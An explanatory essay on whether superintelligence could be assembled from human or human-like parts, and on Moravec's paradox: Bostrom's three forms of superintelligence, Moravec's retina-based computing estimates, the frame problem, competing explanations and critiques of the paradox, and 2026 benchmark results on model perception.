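# Building superintelligence from humans or human-like parts, and why tasks easy for people are hard for computers

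## The two claims and how they are connected

Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. One way to get such a system would be to write or train a single program until it surpasses its makers. The assembly claim is that skilled programmers might instead build one by connecting parts that are already about as intelligent as people, so that the whole does what no part could do alone. The parts might be people at keyboards, computer copies of human brains, or AI programs with roughly human abilities.

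Moravec's paradox is the observation that some abilities people find easy are hard to give a machine, while some they find difficult are easier. Nearly everyone can see a room, walk across it and know that a full cup will spill if it tips, but engineers found these abilities very hard to reproduce. Chess and algebra, which most people find difficult, were comparatively easy to program. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave the best-known statement of it in 1988.

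Either claim could be true without the other. They are connected because the paradox is about abilities that programmers cannot write down, and the assembly claim is about building with parts that have such abilities without anyone having written them.

### What the words mean

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), a weekly series of posts on the book, quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. A machine slightly better than a good professional does not qualify, and neither does a chess program, however strong. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so a single program could meet it, and in principle so could ten thousand people with a good enough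 way of working together.

"About as intelligent as people" is a much looser phrase, and Grace lists several ways to read it. It could mean doing what a person does at any cost, or doing it for what a person would cost. It could cover all paid work or only mental work, and it leaves open which people set the standard. If a machine has to be at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first one to pass will be far better than humans at many of them. The phrase could also mean a machine that is merely competitive with a person, better at some things and worse at others, but Grace thinks people seldom use it that way because it is hard to define usefully. For example, if the test is what a company would pay, a microscope might already be superhuman. "Merely competitive" is still the natural reading for the assembly claim, because the parts have to do the jobs in the plan, but no single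 part has to do them all.

A component here is a person, an emulated brain or an AI model that forms part of a larger system. An emulated brain is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. The AI models that matter most here are language models, which are a type of neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a great many numbers on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. A language model learns to predict text, and now often images too, and people use it to solve many kinds of problems. An AI model is an agent when it pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as running code or searching. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide the work on one task.

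### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which an intellect could be super. Grace summarises them in a later post of the series, *Superintelligence 5* (2014).

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. An emulated brain running a thousand times faster than the original would do nearly three years of thinking in one day. The world around it would seem very slow, and Bostrom suggests that it might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Thinking faster does not speed up natural processes, however. One participant in the discussion under Grace's post gave the example of a farmer who is ten times as quick but still gets only one summer a year.

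A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present group or person. It does best on work that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and it can be improved by adding more minds or organising them better. The closest existing thing is a large company, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, although Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Grace illustrates where a company's intelligence lies with the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can try to stop the thief, but does so no faster than a person guarding their own gum. Any extra intelligence the company contributes was applied months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there.

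Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence compares an intellect with human beings, but a collective has to outperform existing collectives, which keep improving. Bostrom allows that the growth of population and organisation since the Pleistocene (the epoch of the ice ages) produced something superintelligent by the standards of that time. Grace finds this strange, because if something special happens once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would expect something similar when an organisation reaches it. A threshold that changes over time makes that hard to check. For the assembly claim, this means that connecting human-level parts into something about as capable as a big company would not be enough, since big companies already exist.

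A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, whatever their speed or number. Bostrom uses two analogies to argue that one is possible: the gap between humans and other animals, and people who lack a particular faculty. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but otherwise functions normally. Bostrom infers that this skill depends on dedicated brain circuitry, and that general intelligence does not make up for missing circuitry. If so, there may be faculties that all humans lack. A participant in the discussion cites AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", a part of the mind that would process program code as the visual system processes scenes. A mind with one would notice a bug as readily as most people notice a chair lying on its side.

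It is reasonable to ask whether quality is just a great deal of speed. Another participant suggested a way to tell them apart. As a system gets steadily faster, the time it needs for each task falls steadily, but as its quality steadily improves, the time it needs for some tasks can drop suddenly because it becomes able to produce a solution of the required standard.

Adding speed also differs from adding people, even for a task as small as finding a fact on the internet. Grace reckons that one person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. A collective needs a task that can be divided, it loses effort to communication between its members, and none of its members is as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. Grace therefore suggests that the fast mind could do at least as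 well at anything the collective can do. She considers one exception, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but partly withdraws it because a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. It is harder to say whether numbers can substitute for quality.

### Direct and indirect reach

The three forms are good at different things, so Bostrom distinguishes what a form can do itself from what it can achieve by building another form. Grace calls these its direct and indirect reach. Suppose only a mind with a codic cortex can solve some problem. The problem is then outside the direct reach of a large, well-run collective of ordinary minds. But the collective might still do the research needed to build a mind with a codic cortex, which could then solve the problem. Bostrom holds that each form could ultimately lead to the others, so all three have the same indirect reach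 even though their direct reach differs.

The word "ultimately" is important in that argument because equal indirect reach does not depend on how long each form takes. A form that needs a century of research to reach a given point counts the same as one that needs a week.

The distinction also splits the assembly claim into a strong version and a modest one. In the strong version, the system of connected parts is itself superintelligent. In the modest version, the system only has to be good enough at AI research to build a superintelligence, so it could be slow, expensive and poor at most other things.

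### What Moravec and Knuth said

Early AI research did well on the problems that educated people respect. By 1965, as Moravec recalls in the essay *The Universal Robot* (1991), computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their machines so that the reasoning programs could collect information directly from the world. The reasoning programs were about as good and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot control programs did much worse than a six-month-old baby. They needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether.

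The computer scientist Donald Knuth noticed the same pattern from outside the field. In January 1981 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson asked leading computer scientists what they thought of AI's achievements and prospects, and he later printed some of their answers in *Speed Bumps*, a chapter of a history of the subject. Knuth was intrigued that AI could by then do "essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" but little of what people and animals do "without thinking", which he said was somehow "much harder!"

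Moravec's paradox takes its name from a sentence in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), published seven years after Nilsson's letter. Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers" out of computers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Chess shows the same contrast. A program that receives its opponent's moves through a keyboard can play well, but a robot that had to find and move ordinary pieces on an ordinary board was still complex and unreliable when Moravec wrote *The Universal Robot*. Moravec concluded that reasoning is easier than perception and movement "in an absolute sense", and attributed people's failure to notice this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving.

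Moravec's statement covers only perception and movement, while Knuth's covers anything done without thinking, including common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and consequences that people use without stating it. The other half of Knuth's statement, about tasks that require thinking, overstated what machines could do in 1981. In *AI is research like board games or seeing* (2014), Grace lists activities that plainly involve a lot of thinking and that researchers had hardly tried to automate: theorising about the world, making grand schemes, winning political struggles and starting successful companies. She presumes that these need some of the unthinking skills first. If so, a machine without common sense also lacks the abilities that depend on it, which include a good part of what people mean by intelligence.

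Both remarks describe machines from before language models, and how much of the gap is left in 2026 is a matter for measurement.

### Why the paradox leads to assembly

Nilsson's chapter also describes one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. Before it ran on a computer, its co-author Herbert Simon simulated it by hand, using his own children as the computing elements. They held up note cards showing the current values of the program's variables. Nilsson observes that the children presumably knew nothing of propositional logic, yet the system they formed proved a theorem.

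All the cleverness in that room was in the instructions, and the arrangement worked because someone could write out, step by step, how to prove a theorem. If Simon had instead wanted the children to pick out their mother in a crowded station, any of them could have done it immediately when asked. But nobody could have written the cards for it, because nobody knows the steps well enough to state them.

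The two claims are connected because, when programmers can't write down how to do something, they can use a part that already can. A person already has sight and common sense. An emulated brain would keep them from the original, and a language model learns some of these abilities from the text and images it trains on. The programmers still have to divide the task, send each piece to a suitable component, check the results and combine them. People can state procedures for these steps, so they seem to fall on the easy side of Knuth's line, though they may be harder than they seem, since some organisations do them badly.

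Bostrom defines superintelligence as exceeding people in virtually all domains. Being superb at algebra would not be enough, so its builders must also get sight and common sense from somewhere. The paradox is a reason to take the assembly claim seriously, because assembly offers a way around the difficulty of giving computers these abilities.

Participants in the discussion under Grace's post make something close to the assembly claim themselves. One describes a collective superintelligence as smart because it works out how to solve a hard problem "using moderately smart things". Another describes much of human progress similarly, saying that a very clever person works out how to do something once, and then another clever person breaks it into a thousand steps that ordinary people can carry out. The same participant adds that software has begun to take over those steps.

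Using a component that can already see avoids the paradox but doesn't explain it, because the builder doesn't learn how seeing works. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* compares programmers who work out for themselves how to create intelligence to a student who works out the answers in an exam, and programmers who imitate the brain to a student who copies from a classmate. Copying can produce the right answers with much less understanding.

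The system can also borrow only the abilities its parts have. If a hundred programs all fail to tell a cup from its shadow, connecting them does not by itself produce a system that can. This is rarely a problem when the parts are people, but when they are AI models, it depends on which unthinking skills the models have acquired and how reliable those skills are.

The paradox is an argument against writing a mind by hand, but nobody builds the strongest AI systems that way any more. Training avoids the difficulty of writing the rules, because a network can learn to recognise a face without anyone stating how. The paradox therefore favours both assembly and a single trained mind over a mind built from written rules, but it gives no reason to prefer assembly to a single trained mind. A trained model can be one component of a larger system, or it can be developed into a superintelligence on its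 own.

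## Why skills used without thinking are hard to program

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for Moravec's paradox, based on how long the skill has been evolving, how much computing it takes, whether people can describe how they do it, how many unstated facts it involves, and how easily a machine can detect its mistakes. Several could be true together, but they predict that somewhat different tasks will be hard, so particular cases help to separate them. The explanation affects what someone building a superintelligence from human or human-like parts can do. A builder who lacks only the rules for a skill can train a network instead, but one who lacks computing power has to wait for faster machines or use people.

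### Old skills and recent ones

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world and how to survive in it. Humans began to think abstractly perhaps less than 100,000 years ago and, in Moravec's view, have not yet mastered it. It is therefore harder to build a robot that matches people at walking, which evolution has refined, than to write a program that matches them at algebra, at which they are still beginners. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives a recent version of this account, and adds that playing chess far better than people do isn't computationally difficult because humans are simply bad at chess, as they are at echolocation.

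But a skill's age alone can't explain why it is hard to program. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Epoch AI, 2024), Ege Erdil points out that basic communication is also old, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people can. The length of evolutionary history may also be misleading. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, remarked in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower levels of life, perhaps on cells that did not yet reproduce sexually.

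The argument is also incomplete, because a long history might explain why people see so well but not what makes seeing difficult to reproduce. Explaining the difficulty requires looking at what seeing involves, which Moravec had been doing since the early 1970s.

### What the retina does

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing human abilities require, using the retina as a measuring stick. The retina is the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and it does some processing before anything reaches the rest of the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and it seems to handle about ten images a second. Robot vision programs do a similar job and need about 100 computer instructions for each detection. To do the work of one retina, then, a computer needs:

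1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), so this is 1,000 MIPS. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (1e14) instructions a second.

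The size ratio of brain to retina is rough. Moravec gives the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain more than 30,000 times larger. A later version, which the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes, compares 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina with 1,500 grams of brain, a ratio of 75,000. Rounding up to 100,000 makes little difference in an estimate this coarse.

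Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the figure for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of a brain's power to chess. This is weak support for the result, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

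The estimate explains the paradox by the speed of the computers researchers had. According to Moravec, the machines available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, because falling prices led to more computers rather than faster ones. That is a thousandth of the computing power of a retina. But Moravec puts a person's ability to do general calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. The same laboratory computer was therefore more than a million times faster than a person at arithmetic, but had only a hundred-millionth of the computing power of a whole brain. On this account, reasoning need not be special, and even a slow computer beats people at arithmetic because the brain is so bad at it.

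Moravec pictured human ability as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared growing computer power to a flood that covers the low ground first.

The number is uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls first estimating about 1e12 operations a second by comparing switching in brains and circuits. The retina calculation then gave 1e13 when scaled up by number of neurons and 1e14 when scaled up by volume. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, since it has to be flat and is unusually well optimised. Sandberg's own rough count of signals between groups of cells in the cortex came to 1e16. These figures span four orders of magnitude, but even the lowest is a million times what a 1-MIPS computer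 could do, so the early machines were far too slow by any of these estimates.

A better objection is that AI may have lacked knowledge rather than speed. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), writing alongside Sandberg in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, noted that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on computing power. They had chosen problems limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines wouldn't necessarily help solve. Moravec replied that unconscious intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which concedes much of the point.

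McCarthy had made a sharper objection two decades earlier. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) assumed that human vision applies about 1,000 simple operations to each million-point image. The laboratory's computer took 160 seconds for each operation, so McCarthy calculated that it would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to process one picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If raw power were the only thing lacking, the laboratory should have been able to show a very slow program that understood one photograph. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the power, and thought that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough.

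Moravec's best answer is that computing power also determines how quickly researchers learn. The 1976 essay argues that faster machines would let them compare impractical schemes by experiment, just as flight is much easier to study once you have an engine strong enough to get something off the ground. At two days a picture, a laboratory could test fewer than 200 a year. Moravec also never thought conceptual problems could be the main obstacle in perception. *Ripples and Puddles* says this idea "can seem plausible for reasoning" but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

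Events have mostly supported Moravec on vision. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan dates the breakthrough in object recognition to 2012 or 2013, when researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. He adds that most of the scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s. Early machines had too little computing power for perception, though the networks also needed example images to learn from. But enough computing power has not made every physical skill easy. Erdil estimates that a single H100, a graphics chip for AI work, has about the raw processing power of a brain, yet no machine could do a plumber's job when those chips went on sale.

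### Knowing more than one can tell

Nobody could have written Simon's children a set of cards telling them how to find their mother in a station. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the general reason in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell."

In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and Seymour Papert were building a robot at MIT to stack children's blocks using a mechanical hand and a television camera. Minsky describes the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of the book *The Society of Mind*. The team eventually needed hundreds of programs, including ones to find the edges of the blocks, recognise the hand itself, check by touch that things were where they appeared to be, plan the moves, and confirm that each move had happened. They also had to stop the robot from taking blocks out of the tower it was building to make the same tower taller, something no adult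 would think to mention to a child. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

*Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) argues that people are only slightly aware of what goes on in their own minds, and that most of what they believe about it is guesswork. Noticing a mental step may be a sign that the step isn't running smoothly. If so, people can describe only the skills they perform badly, and a programmer who relies on their descriptions gets usable instructions for long division but almost none for seeing.

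Grandmasters can't fully explain their chess either, which is a problem for this explanation. Moravec describes the mental steps behind good chess as "complex and hidden", and the same is true of finding a proof. Programmers still built machines that play chess at the top level, because they didn't need the grandmaster's method. Deep Blue's makers consulted grandmasters on how to score positions, but most of its strength came from looking an average of fourteen half-moves ahead at very high speed. So hidden rules are an obstacle only when there is no other way to do the job, and there was no other way to recognise faces until researchers could train networks to do it.

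### The facts nobody writes down

Anyone who tries to write everything down almost immediately runs into a difficulty that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and named the frame problem. It arises in programs that use logic to reason about the effects of actions.

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug of tea from the kitchen table to a desk in the study. The programmer gives it a rule that if it carries the mug from one place to another, the mug is then in the second place. When the robot carries out the action in its model of the house, it correctly infers that the mug is on the desk. But it can't infer that the study door is still open or that the kettle is still off, because the rule mentions only the mug. A person would take both for granted, since moving a mug doesn't affect doors or kettles. The programmer has to add a rule that if the door was open before the robot moved the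 mug, it is open afterwards, and a similar rule for the kettle.

If the robot keeps track of 50 facts about the house and can perform 20 actions, there are 1,000 pairs of a fact and an action, and nearly all of them need a statement that the action doesn't change the fact. Adding one fact, such as whether the window is open, requires up to 20 more statements. Adding one action after that, such as opening a drawer, requires up to 51 more.

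An obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays the same unless another rule changes it. Logicians found ways to state this rule properly, and it removes most of the thousand statements. But the programmer must now list everything that does change. Moving the mug also moves the tea and the spoon in it. It doesn't move the coaster, unless the coaster has stuck to the bottom. If the mug was holding down some papers beside an open window, they may now be on the floor. Accounting for these indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

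A program also has to judge whether the action will work at all. The handle may be too hot, or someone may be standing in the doorway. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and anyone who reads this list can think of another condition. This is the qualification problem, and a default rule doesn't solve it so easily. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher and early AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, included a similar problem, "The Infinity of Facts", among the obstacles to programming.

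Chess has none of this. A move changes at most four of the 64 squares, the rules specify which ones, and the physical condition of the pieces doesn't matter. Early expert programs also worked within narrow limits. In *Uncommon Sense*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky notes that a 1956 logic program and a 1961 calculus program each contained only a hundred or so facts, most of them rather alike, yet could solve college-level problems. A child building a house of blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and keep track of what it is doing. Each kind of knowledge needs its own form of description and its own methods. Minsky attributes the difficulty of common sense more to this variety than to the amount of knowledge.

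This explanation is convincing for common sense. It explains less about perception, since the robot's trouble with the door and the kettle begins after it has found the mug. It also doesn't separate the tasks people find easy from the ones they find hard. A family doctor's work is at least as open-ended as carrying tea, and people need years of training to do it.

### Finding out whether an answer is right

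A chess program can detect when it has lost, and a proof-checking program can read a proof line by line and reject it at the first bad step. Both are verifiers, procedures that check an answer more easily or reliably than anyone can find one. With a verifier, a machine can make millions of attempts and keep what works, without a person judging them.

Narayanan suggests that this may be a large part of why computers mastered chess but legal reasoning is harder for them. A program could write a million legal arguments, but it would get no immediate, accurate feedback on which ones were good. Much everyday judgement also lacks such feedback. If a guest makes a tactless remark, the host may say nothing, and the guest may never learn that it was tactless.

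This is probably the most useful of the five explanations for thinking about trained systems, but it fits the paradox worst. Walking is easy to test because a fall is easy to detect. It is difficult to practise because each fall takes real time and may break something, and a simulated floor isn't quite like a real one. Legal argument is difficult for people and, according to Narayanan, for machines too. If feedback is what counts, machines should do well wherever they can check their attempts quickly and without damage, whether or not people find the work hard.

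### Erdil's version of the evolutionary argument

Erdil tries to fix Moravec's appeal to evolution by asking what the brain has that AI systems lack. It could be more computing power, more data or better algorithms, so Erdil starts by measuring the computing power.

A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each one fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and Erdil treats each firing as roughly one multiply-and-add, the basic operation in an artificial neural network. That comes to between 1e14 and 1e16 operations a second. Moravec's figure from the retina is at the bottom of this range and Sandberg's is at the top, although the three kinds of operation aren't strictly the same. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so by this estimate a brain performs a total of 1e23 to 1e25 operations by the age of 30, while it grows up and learns.

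The genome is too small for evolution to have done most of the training in advance and passed on the results. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities and therefore two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which appears to be a slip.) At one byte per synapse, a description of the brain's connections would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times as much, and the genome has to specify the rest of the body too. Moravec observed in 1998 that an insect's genes can specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons, but a human's cannot.

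So the "billion years of experience" can't be detailed knowledge about the world. Genes can carry the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but the child has to learn the rest.

Erdil then compares this with AI. The leading systems of 2024 used at least as much computing as a brain, and far more data than any person takes in. If they had also learned as efficiently as a brain does, they would have been superhuman at everything. They weren't, so the brain must have better algorithms for some things, though clearly not for everything. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them with reasonable accuracy.

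Erdil argues that the brain's advantage should be greatest in skills that are old and where being better made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is too recent. Communication is old but fails the second condition, because being a gifted communicator has little benefit when the animals around you can't understand you. The second condition therefore accounts for communication, which was a counterexample to the simpler argument based on age alone.

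The argument assumes that there were much better designs for evolution to find. Erdil's main evidence for this is that current AI systems perform poorly on some tasks, which is also what the argument is meant to explain. Erdil acknowledges that this evidence isn't decisive. Poor performance could also come from a shortage of suitable data. For example, the internet has plenty of text but very little information about how hard to grip a wet glass.

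In the best part of the account, Erdil explains why the paradox surprises people, and this explanation holds even if the evolutionary part is wrong. People judge how hard a task is by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because some mathematicians may produce ten times as much good research as others, while walking looks easy because nobody does it far better than the average adult. But people may differ little at a task only because natural selection has made nearly everyone very good at it. Erdil draws from this a rough forecasting rule that the wider the gap between typical and top performers with equal training, the sooner a task is likely to be automated.

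The rule is hard to test, as one attempt to apply it shows. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used three language models to score 19,000 tasks from American jobs on how much performance varies, how much digital data exists, how much unspoken know-how the work takes and how large the brain's natural advantage is. Management, technical and scientific jobs scored as most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as least, much as Erdil expected. However, the instructions explained the theory to the models and gave worked examples, so the models were applying the theory and their scores aren't independent evidence that it is true.

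In Schaal's results, tasks that scored high on unspoken know-how tended to look easier to automate on the other three measures. Schaal defined this know-how mainly by seniority and experience, which isn't what Minsky's robot lacked. But the result is still relevant to Polanyi's point, as a reminder that experts know a lot they can't put into words.

### Whether there is a paradox to explain

All of this assumes that the pattern is real. In January 2026 Narayanan objected that nobody had tested it. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. But it is hard to decide which tasks to include. Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups and thinks AI researchers pay attention to only two.

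| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

Every day, programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both people and computers, and nobody writes papers about them. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work because there is hardly any progress to report. Researchers study soccer, which is easy for people but hard for computers, because people show that it can be done. Web search is hard for people but easy for computers, and companies are interested in it because it saves people so much effort. Suppose there were 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for computers. Knowing that a task is easy for people would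 not help you predict whether it is easy for computers. But if you left out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 50 would show a perfect inverse relationship, purely because of how the tasks were selected.

Five years before *Mind Children* came out, Allen Newell (1983), another founder of AI, called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is easy to automate and recognition is hard. He traced the belief to a split between two groups of researchers. Those who worked on pattern recognition thought in terms of continuous quantities and mostly ended up in electrical engineering departments. Those who worked on games, puzzles and proofs wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and they became the AI community. Each group chose tasks that suited its methods. By 1971 the main AI conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition. It isn't surprising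 that reasoning looks easier than recognition if the people who call themselves AI researchers all use tools suited to reasoning.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, makes nearly the same argument as Narayanan. Its author thinks that how hard a task is for people has little or no correlation with how hard it is for computers, and that people remember the surprising cases. Any table of such tasks can also become outdated. The post lists protein folding as hard for both people and computers, but a reply points out that the program AlphaFold by then made mistakes only on extremely hard or unknown folds.

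The selection argument is strong against the slogan that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. It is weaker against Moravec, who compared perception and mobility with checkers and intelligence tests. Moravec's claim depends only on those few comparisons, not on a sample of all possible tasks, and in 1988 they had come out as Moravec described.

Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning looked easy because of programs like STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks. These programs worked in small closed worlds with complete rules and failed quickly outside them. Reasoning about the open world needs common sense, which the paradox is supposed to count as hard for machines. So reasoning was easy for machines only where someone had already removed the difficulties. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that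 a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

Moravec would have accepted more of this than Narayanan allows. He had already written in *Mind Children* that reasoning works only because older, unconscious knowledge supports it. In the 1998 exchange with Hanson, he said that McCarthy, Newell and others had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to get full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. Moravec and Narayanan do disagree about whether abstract thought is, as Moravec put it, "not all that intrinsically difficult". The frame problem is good evidence for Narayanan's side, at least for reasoning about everyday settings like kitchens rather than formal games like chess.

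The strong claim that reasoning is impossible without these other skills is harder to accept. Erdil notes that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots, so a good deal of what people count as thinking could evidently be developed without first solving physical movement. Perhaps text carries enough of the older knowledge to make this possible. Narayanan admits to possibly being wrong about reasoning and says a breakthrough could come at any time.

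### A claim about particular skills

A commenter under the forum post suggests how the selection argument and the original observations could both be right. Tasks of one kind may vary in difficulty by many factors of ten, while the range from what people find easy to what they find very difficult spans perhaps one factor of ten. Within vision, or within arithmetic, the problems that are harder for people might almost always be harder for machines too. But a computer of any given period will usually be far above the narrow human range in one kind of task and far below it in another, so it may easily do a sum that people find hard and still fail to interpret a photograph that people find easy.

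*CogToM* (2026) gives some evidence of this sort of pattern in questions about what other people know, want or feel. It compares how often two human experts agreed on the answers with how often language models got them right. On most types of question, the two rates rose and fell together, which is the opposite of an inverse law. But on a cluster of exceptions, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models scored between 30% and 80%, with the lowest scores on questions about perception. Agreement between two experts is only a rough measure of how easy a question is, since people can also disagree because it is badly worded. Still, the comparison is close to the plot Narayanan asked for, though it covers only a small range of tasks.

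Moravec's paradox now amounts roughly to the observation that particular skills were hard to program, for different reasons. Early computer vision lacked computing power and a way to learn from examples, and nobody who tried to list common-sense knowledge succeeded. These cases don't justify concluding that a machine can't do a new task just because a child can. Object recognition used to be a standard example of the paradox, but people stopped using it after 2013.

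## Seeing, common sense and handling objects: what machines still get wrong

The best AI models of late 2026 can prove famous mathematical conjectures, but they sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. On written common-sense questions, they score about as well as people, with some odd exceptions. They are much less reliable when they have to look closely at a picture, and robots still often fail at household jobs that most adults find trivial. Anyone building a larger system out of AI models also needs to know which of these weaknesses the models share.

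### Seeing

A person looking at a picture keeps moving their eyes, and what they have just seen helps them decide where to look next. A language model that accepts images receives the picture only once, as a fixed series of tokens, the units in which it also receives text. It works from those tokens but can still draw on different parts of the image as it reasons, so it need not do worse than a person. Three tests from the second half of 2026 gave very different results.

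*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how dependably models answer easy questions. The team, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word. Many prompts have no picture and involve simple arithmetic, logic or following instructions. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

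Anyone who leaves a model unsupervised also needs to know whether it will get the same easy task right every time, even if the details change a little. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model is right consistently, across repeated tries and across the versions in a family. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 12 models in the main comparison scored 18.6%, although it too could solve nearly every family at least once in four tries.

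A low error rate is enough to cause a drop like this. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random. The chance that it gets four answers in a row right is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

The chance of getting 16 answers in a row right is about 0.61. A system that passes work from one model to the next depends on long runs of correct answers, so the stricter score is more relevant to its builder.

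Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, found a far larger gap. Their test, ActiveVision, consists of puzzles that nobody can solve at a glance. In one type, the model has to count the separate loops in a tangle of ropes lying on driftwood. In others, it has to follow a chain of arrows to its end, or count the patches of cloth with exactly the same outline as a template. A program generated each puzzle as a diagram, so the correct answer was known, and an image generator then redrew the diagram as a realistic photograph.

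The researchers deliberately used shapes and positions that are hard to put into words. Twenty dots scattered over a page form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction, and no short description captures them all. A model that sums up the picture in a sentence and then reasons from that sentence has lost the information it needs.

The test had 85 puzzles, five of each of 17 types. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 types. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per puzzle. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made each puzzle nearly a hundred times as expensive but improved its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, the model did no better with the picture than without it.

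The models missed a larger share of objects when there were more to count. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. When comparing two panels, they tended to answer wrongly that nothing had changed.

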